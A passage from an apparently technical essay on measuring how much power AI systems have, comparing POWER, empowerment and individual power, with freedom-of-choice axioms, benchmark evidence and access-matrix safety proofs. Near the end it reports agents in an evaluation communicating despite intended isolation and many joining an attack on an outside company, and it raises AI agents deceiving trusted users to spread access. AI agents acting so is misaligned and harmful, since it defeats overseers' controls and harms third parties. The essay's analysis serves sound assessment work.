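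Counting trajectories ranks the display system far above the office system, mostly because the display can show the same messages in different orders. POWER does not give the display this advantage, because its rewards belong to single states and add up over time. An agent that can show its favourite message three times gains nothing from being able to arrange three messages in every possible order. POWER therefore rises with the traveller's extra freedom but not with every change of sequence.

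A reward for the current message cannot express a goal that depends on the sequence of messages, such as showing an evacuation order before a weather report. An assessor can include such goals by recording the history in the state, but then POWER, too, depends on how the model divides the world into states.

### How much POWER a count can guarantee

Despite these objections, Turner suggests that counts of reachable states and empowerment both provide lower bounds on POWER. The idea is that an agent able to reach *N* states at step *t* can at least pick the best of them, and should do no worse than average the rest of the time. If *w* is the weight of that step, (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, the proposed bound is:

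POWER ≥ (1 − *w*) × the average reward + *w* × the expected highest of *N* rewards

Turner states this as a conjecture for states the agent can reach at step *t* and at no other step. A second conjecture replaces *N* with 2 to the power of the agent's empowerment. It applies to deterministic worlds with a state the agent can never leave, and an assessor may use whichever step gives the strongest bound.

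If a traveller chooses between two towns and then has to settle in the same village either way, the bound is exact. With uniformly distributed rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, both the bound and the traveller's POWER are 0.583.

Picking the best state now can force an agent into a worse one later. Suppose the traveller chooses one of two towns and then has to alternate between them forever. The traveller still has two options at the first step, so the formula still gives 0.583. But visiting the better town first means visiting the worse one second, so POWER is only 0.556. This world does not contradict the second conjecture, because it has no permanent resting place. It does suggest that the agent must be able to reach the resting place, since adding an unreachable one would not raise the traveller's POWER.

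Even if the conjectures are correct, the bounds can be very loose, because they count the agent's choices at only one step. For the display system, the 12 messages available at the first move give a lower bound on POWER of 0.71 at a discount rate of 0.5 and 0.54 at a rate of 0.9, while the true figure is 0.92 in both cases. A high count would therefore show that an agent has some POWER, but an agent with a low count could still have a lot.

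### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) developed a different goal-based measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They designed it to measure people's power, as part of an objective that would make an AI system preserve that power without guessing what anyone wants. An assessor could apply the same formula to an AI system, given a model of how the system would behave if it had each goal.

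In this approach, a goal is a set of states in which someone has got what they wanted. "Hire at least one person" is the set of all office states with one or more hires. For each goal, the assessor calculates how likely the agent is to attain it when trying to. The 2025 paper uses the plain probability. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham reduce it for delay, with three rules:

1. If the goal already holds, the score is 1.
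2. If the process has ended and the goal does not hold, the score is 0.
3. Otherwise, the score is the discount rate multiplied by the expected score at the next step.

With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that is certain to attain a goal in three steps scores 0.9³, or about 0.73. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of these rules from six axioms, one of which is that a score is zero only when the goal is out of reach. The axioms also allow more complicated formulas, and Heitzig and Potham describe their choice of the simplest one as pragmatic.

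The next task is to combine the scores for all the goals into one number. The 2025 paper uses a formula chosen for its convenient properties, and the 2026 paper shows that seven axioms lead to the same formula.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the scores matter, not which goals have them |
| Monotonicity | A better chance at any goal means more power, and small changes have small effects |
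| Independence | A goal with the same score in two states does not affect which state gives more power |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the agent has no chance of attaining changes nothing |
| Reliability | Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power |
| Delay | Discounting every goal by the same factor does not change any ranking |
| Additivity | Power in two unconnected situations is the sum of the power in each |

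The first four axioms mean that the assessor must transform each score separately and add up the results. Reliability makes the transformation curve upwards, and the delay axiom then requires it to raise each score to a fixed power greater than 1. Additivity requires a logarithm of the total. With an exponent of 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, the formula is:

individual power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

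where C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on are the scores for the different goals. If an agent can attain any of *k* goals with certainty and without delay, each term is 1, the sum is *k*, and individual power is log₂ *k*. The sum inside the logarithm is the effective number of goals. For a single move by the vacuum cleaner with the sticking door, the chances are 1 for the hall and 0.9 for the kitchen. Ignoring delay, the effective number is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, and individual power is 0.86 bits.

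Because the measure is logarithmic, it also adds up across independent choices. Someone who can choose any of 4 meals and, separately, any of 8 films can attain 32 combinations. That is 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits for the meals and 3 for the films.

### Should reliability count for more?

The reliability axiom is the most debatable of the seven. Heitzig and Potham illustrate it by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The tosses have four possible outcomes, each of which the person can attain with probability ½. Adding the probabilities gives 2 in both cases. Squaring them first gives 2 for the certain outcomes and 1 for the coin tosses, or 1 bit and 0 bits. Most people would probably agree that the certain outcomes give more power.

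The axiom is less obviously right for goals that matter equally. A patient might have to choose between a treatment that restores sight and one that restores hearing, each with a 50% chance of success. Changing these chances to 90% and 10% raises individual power from −1 bit to about −0.29 bits. Yet a patient who does not know which ability they will value more still has the same average chance of getting what they want. POWER would not change either if it gave these two all-or-nothing goals equal weight and ignored delay.

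The argument for an exponent of exactly 2 rests partly on interpretation. When a person can bring about any of *k* outcomes for certain, individual power is log₂ *k*. When each outcome has a chance of 1 in *k* whatever the person does, Heitzig and Potham suggest that "nature" has all the power and the person has none. They think the scores for these two extremes should be equally far from zero, so the second should be −log₂ *k*, and only an exponent of 2 gives that score.

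As a result, individual power can be negative. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by requiring every state to satisfy at least one goal, so the agent has always attained at least one. The table below compares the measures without this requirement. It treats each possible end state as one goal and ignores delay, and its POWER column assumes independent uniform rewards.

| System | Possible end states | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Individual power (bits) |
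|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button that always shows the same message | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| One button that shows any of 12 messages at random | 12 | 0 | 0.500 | −3.58 |
| Office system, tallies only | 10 | 3.32 | 0.909 | 3.32 |
| Display system | 12 | 3.58 | 0.923 | 3.58 |
| Office system with a ledger | 27 | 4.75 | 0.964 | 4.75 |

The measures all rank the three systems whose actions have guaranteed results in the same order, but they differ on the two single buttons. A user can't control the message from either button, and empowerment and POWER give the two equal scores. Individual power gives the random button a far lower score because nobody can rely on it for anything. This lower score isn't clearly better, since someone who needs one particular message has some chance of getting it from the random button.

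### How the measures are related

Individual power and empowerment are equal in the last three rows because those systems involve no chance. Heitzig and Potham prove a more general relation for an agent that makes one choice, always picks the action most likely to attain its goal, and has one possible goal for each outcome. If the exponent is 1, so that the formula adds up the probabilities, the agent's individual power is never less than its empowerment.

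Empowerment is never more than individual power. This follows from Ji and colleagues' result that empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball containing the results of every action. Dividing the best probability the agent can achieve for each outcome by the sum of these probabilities, *Z*, gives a probability distribution. No action makes any outcome more than *Z* times as likely as this distribution does. The results of every action therefore lie within log₂ *Z* of it, so the radius is at most log₂ *Z*, which is the individual power. For the vacuum cleaner, *Z* is 1.9, so the individual power is 0.93 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.76 bits.

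With a higher exponent, individual power is compared with an adjusted form of empowerment, which subtracts a penalty for outcomes that remain uncertain after the agent has acted. For the vacuum cleaner and an exponent of 2, individual power is 0.86 bits and adjusted empowerment is 0.57 bits.

The proof covers only a single choice. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar relations hold over several steps, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since proved a chain of bounds for whole trajectories. The inequality can also fail if the agent makes mistakes, because individual power accounts for those mistakes and empowerment does not. POWER normally assumes a perfect agent too, although Turner and colleagues also define a version for limited agents.

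Individual power is closer to POWER than its formula suggests. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to averaging success over equally likely goals, multiplying by the number of goals and taking the logarithm. In the earlier example, where exactly one of 100 end states is worth anything, a patient agent that can reach *n* of the end states has a POWER of *n* ÷ 100. Multiplying by 100 and taking the logarithm gives log₂ *n*, which is the agent's individual power if each end state is a goal and delay does not matter.

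The total depends on how the assessor lists the goals. If the list included "make three hires" four times in slightly different words, the office system's total with tallies only would rise from 10 goals to 13, and the system would overtake the display without gaining any new ability. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others, or be much broader. One remedy they suggest is to replace the separate list by making every state of the world a goal. The result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

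## What counts as one action or one state

Every count needs a rule for deciding when two options are the same. The display system in the running example has 12 buttons, but a programmer could replace them with one tool, "show message", that takes a number from 1 to 12. An assessor who counts tools would then score the system 1 instead of 12 and rank it below the office system, which scores 3, although the screen could still show the same messages.

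### Duplicate actions and general-purpose tools

Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. Counting actions gives 100, but the agent can choose between only two results. Mutual information understates this choice if the agent picks every action equally often. The agent then reaches the common state 99% of the time, so the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Channel capacity, which empowerment uses, correctly gives 1 bit. It is the highest mutual information that any mix of actions can produce, and the agent reaches it here by taking the unusual action half the time and spreading the other half over the 99 duplicates.

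The error grows with the number of moves. Jung and colleagues studied an agent in a three-state world. The agent had two distinct results available, one of them a state it could never leave. Over five moves it had 32 action sequences, most of which ended in that state. When every sequence was equally likely, the effective number of results fell from 2 after one move to 1.14 after five, while channel capacity stayed at 2.

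Counting each tool as one action undercounts general-purpose tools and overcounts duplicates. According to Stein, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool with access tokens. An agent with all three scores 3, although they are duplicates for reaching Drive. An agent with only the code tool scores 1, although it could use that tool for thousands of other jobs.

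A tool that runs code can be counted as one action, or each script it could run can be counted as a separate action. Neither count shows what an agent could do with the tool. With the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible scripts of exactly 100 characters, but nearly all of them would produce an error, and many of the rest would do the same thing as one another.

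Empowerment deals with both problems by comparing results instead of actions, but the assessor first has to decide which results count as the same. If the state included a log of which of the 100 actions the agent took, the agent's empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 6.64 bits.

### How finely to divide the world

The office system has 27 end states after three moves if the order of its actions matters, but only 10 if it doesn't, which is fewer than the display's 12. An assessor could simplify further and record only whether the system has ever made a payment, hired anyone or signed a contract. Three yes-or-no details have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but only seven are possible after three moves, because at least one of the three things must have happened.

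A system with *n* yes-or-no details has 2ⁿ states, because each new detail doubles the number. Ten details give 1,024 states and 20 give more than a million. With 300 details there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. A detail with more than two possible values multiplies the number of states by its number of values. Jung and colleagues' simulated taxi drives on a map of 25 squares, and the passenger can be in any of 5 places and have any of 4 destinations, so the model has 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

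Some of these details are harmless. If the model also records the weather, which the taxi cannot affect, the number of states goes up but the taxi's empowerment stays the same. But trivial details that a system does control cause problems.

Taking logarithms makes the numbers smaller but doesn't solve this problem. Under Heitzig and Potham's additivity axiom, someone who can set 20 light switches independently has 20 bits of individual power, if each combination of settings is a goal. Someone who can choose freely among 1,000 careers has about 10 bits. Few people would agree that the first person has more power. An assessor could reduce the first person's score to 1.6 bits by describing the lighting as bright, dim or off, but would have to judge that the individual lights don't matter.

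Continuous quantities have no natural count. Suppose a heater can hold a room at any temperature from 10 to 30°C. It has infinitely many possible results, or 21 if the assessor rounds to whole degrees. For the same heater, rounding to whole degrees Fahrenheit gives 37 results (50 to 86°F), and rounding to tenths of a degree Celsius gives 201.

Jung and colleagues make empowerment finite by adding random noise to the result, but someone has to choose the amount of noise. If the noise spreads each setting evenly over one degree Celsius, the heater's empowerment is log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. If the noise covers only a tenth of a degree, the empowerment is log₂ 201, or 7.7 bits. The choice is easy to justify for a robot whose sensors have a known precision, but harder for an AI system that can affect prices, opinions and the wording of contracts.

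### Why count options at all?

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three plausible axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the "naive" one, which simply counts the options. In plain terms, the axioms are:

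1. **No choice.** Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom.
2. **Some choice.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, never changes how they rank.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a short proof, which also assumes that the ranking is transitive: if one set ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third. The idea is easiest to see with four tools that send an email, make a payment, hire someone and sign a contract:

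1. By the first axiom, email alone ties with hiring alone.
2. Adding payment to both sides, email and payment tie with hiring and payment.
3. Payment alone also ties with signing alone. Adding hiring to both sides, hiring and payment tie with hiring and signing.
4. Email and payment therefore tie with hiring and signing.

Repeating these swaps shows that any two sets of equal size tie. The second axiom ranks email and payment together above email alone. Adding the same options to both sides of that comparison shows that any set beats the same set with one option removed. A set of five options therefore beats any of its four-option subsets, and because all sets of four tie, it beats every set of four.

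Foster then weakens the axioms to find out which one produces the result. In the weaker version, adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, and independence covers adding options but not removing them. The only rankings that satisfy these axioms count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. With a ceiling of 10, for example, the display system's 12 end states tie with the office system's 27. Foster concludes that the key assumption is the first axiom, which treats all single options as equal.

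#### Near-identical options

Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, give an example that casts doubt on independence instead. Perhaps a traveller who has to go by blue car is as free as one who has to go by train. If both can also take a red car, the first can choose between two cars, while the second can choose between a car and a train, and it seems wrong to say that they are still equally free.

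This example is a problem for Foster's view, which treats the half of independence that concerns adding options as fundamental to freedom. In the example, adding an option breaks a tie, which even the weaker form of the axiom forbids. In the same way, a second email account adds little to the power of an agent that already has one, but a lot to the power of an agent that can only make payments. How much an option adds depends on what the agent can already do, which a count of options cannot reflect.

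#### Bad options

The economist Amartya Sen objects that counting options ignores their quality. In an example that Foster bases on Sen's work, one set contains a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and another contains a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one, but counting ranks the two sets equally. Foster accepts that counting may be the best anyone can do when they know nothing about the options, but points out that people usually know something.

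It is tempting to respond by ignoring options that nobody would want. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* shows that this conflicts with other plausible conditions:

- A set has some value as a choice if rational people could disagree about which option in it is best.
- Adding an option that any rational person must rank below those already available does not increase this value.
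- Adding an option never reduces it.
- A single option has no value as a choice.
- The ranking is transitive.

A simple case shows the tension, if the second condition covers any option worse than the best one available. Suppose everyone would prefer an excellent job to either of two ordinary jobs, but people disagree about which ordinary job is better. The excellent job alone offers no choice, and adding the ordinary jobs adds no value because nobody would take them, so the set of all three should be worth nothing. But that set includes the choice between the two ordinary jobs, which has some value, so the set should also be worth something.

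The paradox concerns the value of freedom, but measures of power must also violate one of its conditions. Empowerment violates the second, since it counts options that nobody would want. POWER violates the fourth, because if every goal in the distribution ranks the excellent job highest, an agent that can get only that job scores higher than one that can choose between the ordinary jobs.

### Measuring diversity instead

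An assessor could deal with near-identical options by measuring how different the options are. Entropy, the usual starting point, doesn't measure this. Bervoets and Gravel point out that biologists' entropy index gives the same score to a world divided equally between two species of fly as to one divided equally between chimpanzees and seahorses. Empowerment has the same weakness because it is built from entropy. An agent that can reliably produce either of two results has 1 bit of empowerment, whether the choice is between two fonts or between war and peace.

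Bervoets and Gravel review several alternatives that economists have proposed. In 2000, the economists who proved the counting theorem suggested sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. Two cars would then count as one option, and a car and a train as two. This also helps with continuous quantities. If temperatures within one degree Celsius of each other are similar, the heater's settings form 11 groups when the assessor records whole degrees, 19 with tenths and 20 with hundredths. The number never exceeds 20, however fine the scale becomes. However, the method doesn't allow for degrees of similarity between options.

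Weitzman's 1992 method uses numerical distances between options. Nehring and Puppe instead give each attribute a value and add up the values of the attributes found in the set, counting each attribute once. Both methods need more precise information than anyone is likely to have. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists could agree that a chimpanzee differs from a bee exactly twice as much as a trout differs from a salmon. It would be at least as hard to say how many times more a hire differs from a payment than one screen message differs from another.

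Their own method needs only a ranking of pairs from most to least different. It compares two sets by the most dissimilar pair in each. This is much easier to apply, but it ignores everything else in the sets. In their example, being able to walk or take a train offers as much diversity as being able to walk, cycle, drive or take a train. They acknowledge this weakness and suggest breaking ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs.

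### Splitting an outcome raises POWER

Averaging over goals does not automatically remove duplicates. In 1995, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a measure of freedom that closely resembles POWER. It averages the value of the best available option over the preferences a person might turn out to have. Foster shows that this measure reduces to counting options if every possible preference ordering is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it equals or beats, including itself.

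If there are *N* possible options and no ties, the average value of the best of *m* options is (*N* + 1) × *m* ÷ (*m* + 1). This is a constant multiple of POWER with *m* permanent end states and independent uniform rewards.

The following calculation is not Turner and colleagues' own, but it uses their measure. Suppose an agent can settle in any of *n* end states, so its POWER is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). An assessor then decides that one of these states is really *k* different states, all of which the agent can choose between, and gives each its own independent reward. The model now has *n* − 1 + *k* end states, so POWER becomes:

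(*n* + *k* − 1) ÷ (*n* + *k*)

For the office system with tallies only, *n* is 10 and POWER is 10/11, or 0.909. If the assessor divides "three hires" into four versions, according to which team the new staff join, POWER rises to 13/14, or 0.929. The office system then exceeds the display's 12/13, or 0.923, because it is described in more detail. The heater's POWER rises more, from 0.955 in whole degrees Celsius to 0.995 in tenths, if every setting has an independent reward.

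The increase depends on the agent controlling which version occurs. If chance decides, splitting can reduce POWER. Suppose an agent can choose between two end states, for a POWER of 0.667. If one of them is split into two versions with independent rewards, and a coin toss decides which version occurs, POWER falls to 0.646. The expected reward from the coin toss is the average of the two rewards. That average is less likely to be very high than a single reward, so it is less useful to an agent that picks the better option.

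The result also depends on whether goals assign different rewards to the four versions of "three hires". If all four always have the same reward, POWER stays at 0.909. If only some goals reward them differently, the office system has more POWER than the display only when those goals make up more than about 72% of the total.

#### Goals that depend on features

Giving every state an independent reward makes proofs easier but is unrealistic. Designers usually reward features of the world, such as points in a game or the amount of ore in a chest, and nobody could value a trillion states separately. When rewards depend only on features, two states with the same features have the same reward, so splitting a state into copies with the same features doesn't change POWER.

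The choice of features can greatly reduce the number of options that matter. Suppose a goal assigns one value to payments, one to hires and one to contracts, each drawn independently between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average value of the office system's three actions. The best plan is to repeat whichever action has the highest value, so only 3 of the 10 tallies can be the single best result, and POWER falls from 10/11 to 3/4.

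This is more realistic for many goals, but the assessor now has to choose the features and decide how finely to divide them, instead of how finely to divide states. If the hiring tool can recruit either engineers or cleaners, and the assessor gives each its own value, the office system has four features and its POWER is 4/5.

### Who decides which differences matter?

One answer is to count two states as different only if the system's sensors can distinguish them, as the original version of empowerment does. This sets a definite limit on how finely states are divided, but it leaves out effects the system cannot detect. A display system with no camera would score 0 bits, and an office system that could detect only how many payments it had made would have 4 end states and score 2 bits.

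Another reply is to use goals to decide what counts as one state, as Heitzig and Potham do. "Hire at least one person" remains one goal however many details the model records about the new employee. Needless detail in the states then doesn't affect the measure of individual power, provided that the assessor doesn't turn every state into a goal.

The formula does not correct for duplicates in the list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it treats every goal on the list as equally likely, so a goal that the assessor lists four times in different words gets four times the weight of a goal listed once. Writing the list therefore involves a judgment about what is worth wanting, whether or not the assessor intends to make one.

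The most sensible reply for AI systems is probably to count outcomes as different when the difference matters to the people affected. Suppose the display's 12 messages are four announcements, each in three languages. If everyone who sees the screen reads all three languages, the system has four different outcomes. But if some people read only one, the choice of language determines who can understand the message, so 12 is a better count.

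This approach requires a judgement about importance, which the definition of power as a range of outcomes was supposed to avoid. But the alternatives also involve judgements, which are harder to notice when they are hidden in a data format or a unit of measurement. An assessor can at least write down the rule and check whether other reasonable rules give the same ranking, which they do not in the running example.

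| What distinguishes one end state from another | Display system | Office system | Higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact message; order of office actions | 12 | 27 | Office |
| Exact message; number of payments, hires and contracts | 12 | 10 | Display |
| Exact message; which kinds of office action have happened | 12 | 7 | Display |
| Announcement in any language; number of payments, hires and contracts | 4 | 10 | Office |
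| Announcement in any language; whether anyone was hired | 4 | 2 | Display |
| What the system can sense, with no camera on the screen and only payments visible to the office | 1 | 4 | Office |

Each system ranks higher in half of the rows, and most of the rows would be useful to someone. An accountant needs to know how many payments the office system has made, while an employment lawyer may care only whether it hired anyone. They could rank the two systems differently without either being wrong.

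## Having an option and being able to use it

Assessors can agree on what counts as one option and still disagree about whether a system has an option it has no way of finding. POWER normally assumes that an agent follows the best policy for each goal. Turner and colleagues point out that this gives a strange result for a lottery. Winning counts as something a player can do because some policy chooses the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a player who doesn't know which ticket to choose has the power to win.

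### POWER for limited agents

Turner and colleagues develop this point with an environment in which the number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half of the actions lead to a left branch and half to a right branch. On the left, half lead to one permanent end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth.

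An agent that tries actions at random soon finds three of the end states, the two on the left and the common one on the right. It will almost certainly never find the other two. Even at a trillion actions a second since the Big Bang, it would have tried fewer than 10³⁰.

The researchers score such an agent by replacing the best possible policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. The table gives the results for independent uniform rewards as the discount rate approaches 1.

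| Agent | POWER at the start | On the left branch | On the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Can find three end states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Can find all five end states | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that knows nothing behaves the same way whatever its goal, so it gets the average reward of 1/2. The other scores follow from the earlier formula, *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), where *n* is now the number of end states the agent can find. The left branch gives more POWER to the agent that can find three end states, but the right branch gives more to the perfect agent.

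On the right branch, the limited agent scores 1/2, the same as a system with no choices at all. If its developer replaces the model with one that can find the two rare actions, the agent's POWER there rises to 3/4, although its tools and permissions are the same. A list of its tools and permissions would not show this change, so an assessment based on such a list goes out of date whenever the model changes.

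An upgrade can also change how two systems compare. Suppose the model that runs the office system never works out how to use the hiring tool. In three moves, it can produce only 8 sequences of payments and contracts. With a dated ledger, its POWER is 8/9, or 0.889, which is below the display system's 0.923. Upgrading to a model that can use all three tools raises the office system's POWER to 0.964, above the display system's.

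Individual power, the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose, accounts for an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent has two buttons that show different messages, but presses the wrong one 20% of the time. Its chance of showing whichever message it wants is 0.8. With an exponent of 1, its individual power is log₂(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.68 bits. Its empowerment, which doesn't take the mistakes into account, is still 1 bit.

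A measure that assumes a perfect agent needs no information about the model, and it allows for any future upgrade. But it counts the agent as able to win the lottery because it could buy the winning ticket, even if it can't know which ticket that is. A measure based on the actual agent describes its current power more accurately, but the assessor has to know how the agent would behave with many different goals.

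Whether a system can use an option it has also depends on time. A person who doesn't know the code for a six-digit lock can't open it in a minute. A program that doesn't know the code either, but can try 1,000 codes a second, will open it within 17 minutes. A fast enough system may therefore soon be able to use an option that it could now find only by luck.

### The same tools with different models

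ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, provides some of the clearest evidence about model skill. Every model has the same moves available in each game. According to The Decoder, every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, although people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

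The benchmark penalises a model for using more actions than people do, so these scores are not simply the share of games it solved. Scores recorded months apart may also differ because the test software changed. ARC Prize's results for a single model avoid the second problem. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. It scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none", so more effort did not always raise the score. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, its best score was 99.9%.

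The games allowed the same moves in all of these runs, so an assessor describing what an agent can do has to record the model's settings and memory as well as its name.

A model can fail to use an available move because it hasn't found the move, or because it has found it but doesn't act on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of each. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory of one game and spent its opening moves clicking on things that fitted the theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect in another game but kept returning to other explanations, such as Tetris and Pong, and never made a plan.

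Evidence from programming suggests a smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tests three models on 642 coding tasks, running each model under three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explain 32% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. These percentages depend on the choice of models, because differences between models of similar strength will explain little of the variance even if a much weaker model would have failed nearly every task.

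The scaffold had a larger effect on the number of tokens (short pieces of text) used per solved task. One of the models, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. With a fixed number of tokens, it could therefore solve about twice as many tasks under the first scaffold.

#### When more tools make an agent worse

An extra tool cannot reduce the POWER of a perfect agent, because the agent can ignore it, but real agents sometimes do worse with more tools. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents that have only a shell, which runs text commands, with agents that also have ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files.

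The larger of two Nemotron-3 models did better with the shell alone than when it also had ready-made tools. Its success rate improved by 3.6% on one benchmark and 5.6% on another, and its costs fell by 53% and 30%. The smaller model benefited from the ready-made tools because it could not reliably carry out the same operations with shell commands. Counting tools would rank the larger toolset higher for both models.

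Agents also don't always use the tools they have. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) records both the tools agents had available and the tools they called. The two differed often enough that the study rejects the assumption that an agent uses the tools it is given.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes being able to call a tool from being able to work with it. Suppose a payment tool stops responding without reporting whether the money left the account. The agent should try again only if the money did not leave, but when both cases look identical to the agent, even a perfect reasoner can't be sure of choosing correctly. A developer could make the agent more powerful by adding a payment status to the tool's reply, without changing the model or giving it any new permission.

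#### From skill at one task to power

Benchmarks like these usually set one goal per task, so they measure skill more directly than power. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which each model runs the same simulated vending-machine business for a year. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. A higher balance shows that a model can get more than others out of the same starting position. Money is useful for many goals, but the test includes only the goal of making money.

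Results from real businesses are harder to interpret. Anthropic and Andon Labs have run a shop with Claude as its manager. For the second phase, they upgraded the model, rewrote its instructions and gave it new tools, so any improvement could have come from any of these changes.

Researchers could test limited POWER directly by giving each model many different goals in the same environment, with the same tools. The sampling bound described earlier would still apply, because it requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1. One run on each of a few thousand randomly chosen goals would therefore give a close estimate. That seems feasible for short tasks but would be very expensive for tasks that take days.

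### When permissions understate reach

An inventory can also understate an agent's power, because the permissions in a configuration file describe its *nominal reach*, and its *actual reach* may be greater. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined an attack on an outside company. Together, they achieved things that none could have achieved alone.

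An assessor who scored each agent separately from its intended permissions would have missed both the extra access and the effect of cooperation. Stix and colleagues allow for extra access in their definition of a "state of vulnerability", a precondition for losing control of AI. In this state, advanced AI systems have enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them on their own. Applying this definition requires working out what a system could acquire, which can be difficult even when software enforces every rule perfectly.

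### Can a computer work out how far access will spread?

Many permission systems let users pass access on to others. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could determine who might end up with a given permission.

An access matrix is a table of permissions. It has a row for each user or program and a column for each file, user or program they might access. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and then takes one or more basic steps, such as adding a right, removing one or creating a new file. For example, Sam can create a file and become its owner, and an owner can let Joe read it.

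Harrison and colleagues call a starting table safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can ever add that right to a cell that lacked it. They proved that no algorithm can decide this question for every permission system. The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model that can run any computer program by reading and writing symbols on a tape:

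1. Each square of the tape becomes a user in the access matrix. Each user owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the user has over itself. The machine's internal state becomes another such right, which belongs to the user for the square that the machine is reading.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that exchanges these rights. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user.
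4. One special right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

An algorithm that could always predict whether the special right will appear could also predict whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this.

The 1976 proof concerns whether a right can appear anywhere it wasn't before, but an assessor usually wants to know whether a particular agent can get access to a particular thing. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li distinguish six versions of the question and prove that no general algorithm can answer this narrower one either. Researchers after 1976 had asserted this result but apparently never proved it.

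#### Systems in which the question has an answer

The theorem shows that no single method works for every system, but an assessor may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues identify two restricted kinds of system for which an algorithm always gives an answer.

In one case, each command takes only one basic step. This is too restrictive for most real systems, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two steps. Tripunitara and Li found that the original analysis of this case wrongly left out commands that remove rights, but they showed that its conclusion was correct.

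In the other, no command can create new users or files. The table then has a fixed size, so an algorithm could in principle check every possible version of it. A table with 10 users, 20 columns and 3 kinds of right has 600 yes-or-no entries and about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible versions. Cleverer methods don't need to check them all, but the general problem probably still takes exponential time. Limits on memory and storage make real systems finite too, so an algorithm can always answer the question for them, but it may take far too long.

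Other systems are much easier to analyse. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976. The time needed to analyse it grows only in proportion to the system's size. A company could make analysis easier by choosing simple rules for its agents. For example, if agents can use their permissions but nobody can pass permissions on, the company doesn't need to analyse how permissions might spread.

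An owner can always give access away, so an assessor who assumed that owners might do anything would count nearly every useful system as unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trustworthy users from the table before asking whether a right can spread. This is reasonable when the threat is a dishonest coworker, but less so when an AI agent might persuade or deceive those users.

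### Proof, simulation and testing

Proving that a right can spread is often much easier than proving that it can't, because the assessor only has to list the commands that spread it, rather than rule out every possible sequence of commands. The same asymmetry affects other ways of measuring reach.

| Method | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a state is unreachable | An upper bound on reach, however skilled the system is | The model of the rules may leave out a route |
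| Simulation | A lower bound, because any state that occurs in a run is reachable in the model | The model may permit things that the real world does not |
| Test of the actual system | A lower bound, because the system can do whatever it did | A failure may be due to the setup, low effort or bad luck |

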